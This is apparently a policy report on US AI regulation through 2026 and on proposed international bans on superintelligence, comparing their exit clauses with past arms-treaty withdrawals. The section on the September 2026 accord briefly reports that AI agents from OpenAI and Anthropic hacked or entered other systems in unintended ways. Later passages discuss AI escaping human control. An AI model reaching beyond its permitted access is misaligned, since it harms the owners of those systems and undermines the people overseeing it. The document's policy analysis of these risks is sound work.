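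The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps made the voluntary process compulsory in practice. It notes that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model on June 26 at the government's request. The group often criticizes Trump, but the order of events supports its argument, since OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product. The group concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration and leading companies agreed on the details of the review process in August but did not make them public.

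In less than 17 months, and without a change of government, Trump went from scrapping a requirement to report safety tests to briefly controlling who could use a model. A new capability and alarm among the security agencies explain this shift better than party politics does.

### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord on safety controls. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had done this.

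Public opinion gave Trump another reason to act five weeks before the midterm elections. In a September poll, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX:

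| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

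The deadlines make it easier to see whether the companies are keeping their promises, but the accord remains voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Like the Iran deal, the accord depends on the executive alone, and a later president could drop it without a vote in Congress.

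### State laws and the new Congress

State laws offer some protection against changes of federal government, because a president cannot repeal them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

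Trump has tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025 he signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House proposed that federal law preempt (replace) them, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Congress has been reluctant to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

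However, the three state laws offer limited protection. Congress could override all of them with a single act, and none has yet been through a change of government in its own state. They also give states no power over chip exports or foreign developers.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The Center for American Progress wants hearings on the administration's model reviews and a law that would let presidents temporarily restrict dangerous models, subject to court review. A federal statute would be harder for a later president to undo than an executive order or a voluntary accord. But Trump can veto the bill, and the two-thirds majority needed to override him would require many Republican votes.

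### Which rules survived

Four federal measures were in place when Trump took office, and two of them survived.

| Measure | Legal form | Age on January 20, 2025 | Industry's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Almost 15 months | Technology groups threatened a challenge | Revoked that day |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Regulation | 5 days | Nvidia opposed it | Dropped before its main duties applied |
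| Chip export controls | Regulations | 27 months | Nvidia opposed them | Kept, then loosened and tightened |
| AI testing center | Office in the Commerce Department | About 14 months | Leading AI companies cooperated | Renamed and expanded |

All four measures depended on the executive, which made them easy to repeal but does not explain why only some survived. The Diffusion Rule and the chip controls had different outcomes even though they were the same kind of regulation, from the same bureau.

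Age is only a slightly better explanation of which measures survived. The oldest measure survived and the newest did not, but the testing center also survived, though it was about as old as the order that Trump revoked.

Support from industry may have helped the testing center, whose agreements were voluntary. It cannot explain why the chip controls survived, since they reduced Nvidia's sales. China hawks in both parties supported those controls, and Trump's first administration had restricted Huawei's chip supply in 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule.

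Survival therefore correlates better with backing from security officials than with the other features, but a security purpose alone did not save Biden's order or the Diffusion Rule. The order required reports on cyberattack and biological weapons risks, and the rule was meant to protect American technology. Both were closely associated with Biden. Trump had promised to repeal the order, and his prior opposition was probably decisive, as with the Iran deal. The reports cost companies little compared with training a large model, so the burden of complying does not explain the order's revocation well.

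Four measures are too few to separate these causes. A rule can also survive while what it does changes greatly, as happened with sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

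## How proposed AI prohibitions would handle withdrawal

The AI rules that changed in 2025 were national. Governments have not yet agreed on an AI prohibition, but researchers have drafted several, and two of these cover in some detail how a country could leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, wants a ban with no end date and would make a departing country give up its AI chips. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, recommends a five-year agreement that a country could leave after four months. The notice periods differ mainly because MIRI and Finke make different assumptions about countries outside the ban.

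### What MIRI would prohibit, and for how long

MIRI's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that nearly every other country would eventually join. The coalition would aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely.

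Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's revoked order. They would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Developers passed the proposed limit some time ago. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

Inspectors would enforce the limit mainly by watching chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to carry out 10^24 operations, so a smaller hidden cluster could do little by itself.

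The coalition would also ban research that makes AI more capable or its training more efficient. Without that ban, the limit on training would gradually lose its effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations at the start.

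The ban might last for decades, and a 20-year ban would have to survive five American presidential inaugurations. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause could reduce the danger substantially, but doubt it would be long enough, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence pursue the goals people intend. They would rather prepare for a long halt and let world leaders shorten it. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of success at solving such problems and expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence.

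### Leaving under Article XV

Article XV of the draft gives the agreement unlimited duration. Changes to the main text would need the consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues present this as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the limits. But it also means that a new American government that wanted looser limits would have to comply or withdraw if China refused to change them. Bush faced the same choice over the ABM Treaty, which he could not amend without Russia's consent.

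The article then repeats the supreme interests clause almost word for word, so a government could decide for itself whether it had grounds to leave. It would have to give 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement day to day. Unlike the NPT and the ABM Treaty, the draft does not require the notice to include a statement of the extraordinary events, so a government with a weak case would not have to set it out.

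During those 12 months, the departing country would have to help inspectors certify that, once outside, it could not train or run dangerous AI. This would include moving all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approved, or making them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say these requirements go beyond any withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. By contrast, a country that leaves the NPT keeps the reactors it built as a member.

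The requirement covers the chips that run permitted AI as well as those that could train more dangerous systems, so a country that left would lose most of its existing AI services. A president who wanted to leave to help the AI industry would have to dismantle much of that industry before withdrawing.

A country that left could also still face "protective actions" under Article XII. If there were credible evidence that any country, member or not, was building superintelligence or about to start, any member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centers. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They would also agree not to retaliate against a member that used force within these rules.

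A former member would no longer be bound by that promise. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, so the former member could treat a strike on its data centers as an ordinary attack. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about how far that right allows a country to strike first. As a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, they cite the 2006 UN sanctions on North Korea, which came almost four years after the withdrawal and did not involve force.

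Enforcement would be hardest against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, would need consensus in the Executive Council. As long as the two countries were the council's only members, each could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still act on its own intelligence, but bombing data centers in a country with nuclear weapons would risk nuclear war.

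### The authors' doubts

Scher and colleagues concede that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create, citing North Korea, which left the NPT and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. They also accept that the agreement may not last as long as it is needed, and that the political will to create it does not yet exist.

They describe stronger measures that they left out of the draft:

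- American and Chinese officials could install killswitches in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's chips.
- New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Members could keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

All three would work better than Article XV against a government that had stopped cooperating, because other countries could act without its help. But all three would also make the agreement harder to accept. An American president would have to persuade 67 senators to let China switch off American data centers. The technology is also unproven. Scher (2025) warned in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, that current chips are not secure enough for such controls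 when a hostile state owns them and may be able to tamper with them.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from If Anyone Builds It, has nearly identical exit terms but different institutions. Its executive council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and a majority could approve an inspection. No single country could then veto an inspection of itself while preparing to leave, though the United States and China might refuse to join a body that could outvote them. The writers call the text an illustration and say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

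### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke's July 2026 proposal starts from a similar limit on the computing used for training. It assumes that China and all the NATO countries sign, that a weaker country outside the treaty could still develop advanced AI, and that members cannot switch off one another's chips. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and studies of past withdrawals suggest that concern for reputation is a weak restraint.

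The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organization would propose the conditions that must be met before members loosen the limits. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

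Finke adapts this approach from the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members first committed mainly to research and added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, so Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. Finke expects experience with the limits to help members write better conditions, but gives no calculation to support the five-year period.

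Good conditions are hard to write because the ones that are easiest to check are often poor measures of the danger. Members could count harmful AI incidents, but a group that wanted to keep the ban could stage some, and a lack of incidents with restricted AI would not show that stronger AI was safe. Finke also considers asking a council of experts to judge the risk, or requiring a capable model that well-paid testers cannot trick into producing harmful output. AI companies would have a strong reason to pass such a test whether or not their systems were safe.

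The four months' notice is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could be free of the limit by the time the outsider was ready to train.

If no outsider could catch up, Finke would include no withdrawal clause. One reason is the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships from 1922. Members could leave that treaty, but not before the end of 1936 and only after two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the earliest possible date. By then it had lasted through several changes of governing party in Britain and one in the United States. This is better evidence for a long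 minimum term than for having no exit.

Finke suggests that even without a withdrawal clause, a member might rely on the Vienna Convention's rule about changed circumstances to leave a treaty if an outsider came close to building more advanced AI than the members had. That argument would probably fail, because the rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI prohibition would foresee this one.

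Under MIRI's draft, members would deny chips to non-members, through export controls and ultimately by force. If that worked, a member could wait 12 months without falling behind anyone.

| | MIRI's draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Unlimited, potentially decades | Five years, with an optional two-year extension |
| How limits loosen | Consensus of the Executive Council | Conditions the members agree on later |
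| Reason for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice period | 12 months | Four months |
| Duties before leaving | Remove or disable chips and chipmaking equipment | None |
| After leaving | Exposed to protective actions | No special rule |
| Countries outside the ban | Members stop them from building advanced AI | At least one might catch up |

The main weakness of Finke's design is that a hostile government could escape the agreement without withdrawing. It could reject the proposed conditions, refuse an extension and let the agreement lapse, much as New START expired in 2026 without a replacement. Any five-year period includes at least one American presidential inauguration. Developers who expected the ban to end could also spend its last years preparing to race ahead, as Finke notes about fixed time limits in general.

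### The five exits under each design

A notice period protects an agreement from a one-term president only if he gives notice late in the term. If the period is 12 months, an American president can give notice in the first 36 months and still complete the withdrawal before the term ends. If it is four months, he has 44 months. Of the four American exits, only the one from Open Skies, announced 40 months into Trump's first term, came too late for a 12-month notice period to end within the term.

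| Exit | With 12 months' notice | With four months' notice | Effect of a rule like MIRI's on removing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | December 2002, six months later than in reality | April 2002, two months earlier | Large, if Bush had obeyed it |
| NPT (North Korea) | October 2003, by North Korea's way of counting | February 2003, by the same method | Large, if North Korea had obeyed it |
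| Iran nuclear deal | May 2019, a year later | September 2018, four months later | None on the United States, which wanted to restore sanctions |
| INF Treaty | February 2020, six months later | June 2019, two months earlier | Small, since the United States had no banned missile ready |
| Open Skies Treaty | May 2021, under Biden | September 2020, two months earlier | None, since the treaty limited no weapons |

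MIRI's 12-month notice period would probably have prevented only the exit from Open Skies. Biden would have taken office with four months of the notice left and could have revoked it. This is uncertain, though, because officials who knew they needed 12 months might have given notice earlier. Finke's shorter period would have let the United States leave all three of its treaties two months sooner than it did.

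A 12-month notice period would have gained the most time for the Iran deal. Trump restored the oil sanctions in November 2018, and the notice period would have postponed them until at least May 2019. European governments could have used the delay to keep negotiating. But the deal was only a political commitment, so Trump might have ignored the notice period too.

The removal rule would have made the biggest difference to the ABM Treaty and the NPT, but only if the withdrawing government cooperated. Bush would have had to give up the radars and interceptors that he was leaving the treaty to develop. He would almost certainly have refused, and Russia was too weak in 2002 to force him. North Korea would have had to hand over its reactor, its reprocessing plant and about 8,000 used fuel rods. It had expelled the inspectors two weeks before it announced its withdrawal, so it is very unlikely that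 it would have let them supervise the handover.

Exit terms would not have addressed the original violation of the INF Treaty, because Russia built its banned missile while still a member. A challenge inspection might have exposed the missile sooner, but under MIRI's consensus rule, a council member in Russia's position could have blocked the inspection.

Under Finke's five-year limit, the ABM Treaty would have come up for renewal in 1977 under Carter, and the INF Treaty in 1993 under Clinton. Both presidents supported the treaties. If the members had then agreed on relaxation conditions, Bush could still have left the ABM Treaty later, and Trump the INF Treaty, with four months' notice. But the Iran deal's five years, counted from the start of its main limits, would have ended on January 16, 2021, four days before Trump left office, so he could have let it expire.

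A two-year notice period, like that of the Washington Naval Treaty, would have left the final decisions on the INF and Open Skies treaties to Biden. It would not have stopped Bush, who won a second term, from leaving the ABM Treaty, or Trump from leaving the Iran deal. A longer notice period gives a treaty some protection from changes of government, but with AI, waiting that long could be very harmful.

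### How far AI could advance during a notice period

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(n/3.6) over a notice period of n months.

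| Notice period | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | NPT | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | ABM and INF treaties | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | MIRI's draft | 10 times |
| 24 months | Washington Naval Treaty | 100 times |

These figures describe unrestrained progress. They suggest how far a country outside the ban could advance while a departing member waited, which is why Finke wants a short notice period. An effective ban would have slowed progress before anyone gave notice. By the time a country restarted after ten years, its researchers might have moved to other work and its chips might be old. Under MIRI's draft, it would also have lost most of those chips. But a restart could go unusually fast at first if companies had kept a stock of untried ideas.

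AI progress before a ban can also make the ban harder to enforce. If the trend METR measured held, the length of tasks AI can complete grew about tenfold in the year after MIRI published its draft. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would work if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that better AI could undermine it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections.

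A country that kept its chips could break the limit long before any of these notice periods ended. A data center with 50,000 H100s, running at half its top speed, could perform 10^24 operations in about 11 hours and 10^26 in about 47 days. A notice period gives other countries useful warning only if the departing country keeps obeying the ban or has already lost its chips.

Scher and colleagues recognize that leaving chips in place may make the breakout time too short. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories at the start, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected that option because it would also end the safe uses of AI. They hope strong inspections and a willingness to enforce the ban will be enough.

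### Why an AI prohibition could be harder to keep

Private companies would have far more to gain from ending an AI prohibition than they had from ending the arms treaties, because they build most advanced AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. Scher compares the market for the chemicals banned by the Montreal Protocol, about $10 billion at the time, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. These figures overstate the gap because they compare a market's size with a company's share value, but the gap is still large. At every election, an industry of that size could support candidates who promised to withdraw from the prohibition.

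Such pressure can last for years. Republicans campaigned for a national missile defense for years before Bush left the ABM Treaty, though much less money was at stake than in AI. A ban might weaken the AI lobby over time by shrinking some companies or pushing them into other work. But MIRI's draft would let companies keep running existing models, so many would survive and still have an interest in building better ones.

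Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors could not check it without seeing a country's economic and military secrets. Instead of a universal treaty, Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. That might reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

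A new government might also not believe that advanced AI is dangerous. Everyone could see what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but a successful AI prohibition would prevent the disaster that might convince doubters. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some experts see little scientific evidence that AI threatens human survival and consider the nuclear comparison a distraction from more realistic problems. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects. They can change in either direction. Trump, for example, went from scrapping safety reports to restricting a model within 17 months.

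Some opponents expect the ban to fail even without a change of government. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, predict that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while China's leaders would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare the violations they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible," since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They argue that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny chips to its rivals.

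The INF Treaty supports part of Dodge and Hochberg's argument, because Russia did cheat and the United States took years to respond. But they overlook that the United States left the ABM Treaty without accusing Russia of breaking it, and left the Iran deal while Iran was complying, so Chinese leaders would have their own reasons to doubt an American promise. Dodge and Hochberg's case against verification also conflicts with the policy they recommend. If the United States can track chips closely enough to keep them from China, inspectors could use many of the same methods to enforce a ban.

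Verifying the research ban would be harder, because it would mean tracking people as well as chips. Scher estimates that the top AI companies employ one or two thousand technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview, but he calls this part of the plan a "question mark." He also warns that tracking researchers would help little once AI did most of the research.

### What could help one last

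The strongest practical advantage of an AI prohibition is that few companies can make the hardware. Nvidia designs many of the most important chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential machines. Scher speculatively estimates that about three factories produce all the main processors for advanced AI chips. McNamara compares tracking these chips to tracking weapons-grade uranium. Leaving the ban would be pointless for most countries if the remaining members stopped selling them chips.

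That advantage may not last for decades. Dodge and Hochberg estimate that these chokepoints will remain useful for five to ten years, in a passage they say the AI model Claude largely wrote from their ideas. To extend that period, MIRI's draft would ban research into better chips and ways of making them. If a ban began soon, countries could use the chokepoints to bring others in, but a government that left in the ban's fifteenth year might be able to make its own chips.

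Several bans have also lasted a long time despite easy exit terms. None of the 189 members Finke counts in the Biological Weapons Convention has withdrawn since it entered into force in 1975, although the notice period is only three months. No country has left the Montreal Protocol either. McNamara observes that the NPT has survived while many US-Russian treaties have collapsed, and credits it with creating a stigma that discourages governments from seeking nuclear weapons.

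These examples show that a ban can outlast many changes of government, but they are imperfect models for AI. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons ban, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted, so a lack of withdrawals does not prove compliance. None of these bans required countries to give up an industry as valuable as advanced AI. MIRI's agreement might have nearly as many members as the NPT, but it would depend on the United States and China. If either left, the other would have little reason to stay, as happened with the INF Treaty.

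Scher's best argument that the ban would last is that a country might gain nothing by breaking it. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would destroy everyone, including its builder. If both governments believed this, each would want to keep the ban even if it distrusted the other, and a change of president would matter less.

The argument weakens if leaders at the time think the danger is real but uncertain. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. A president who accepted that figure might still prefer an American superintelligence to a secret Chinese one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.
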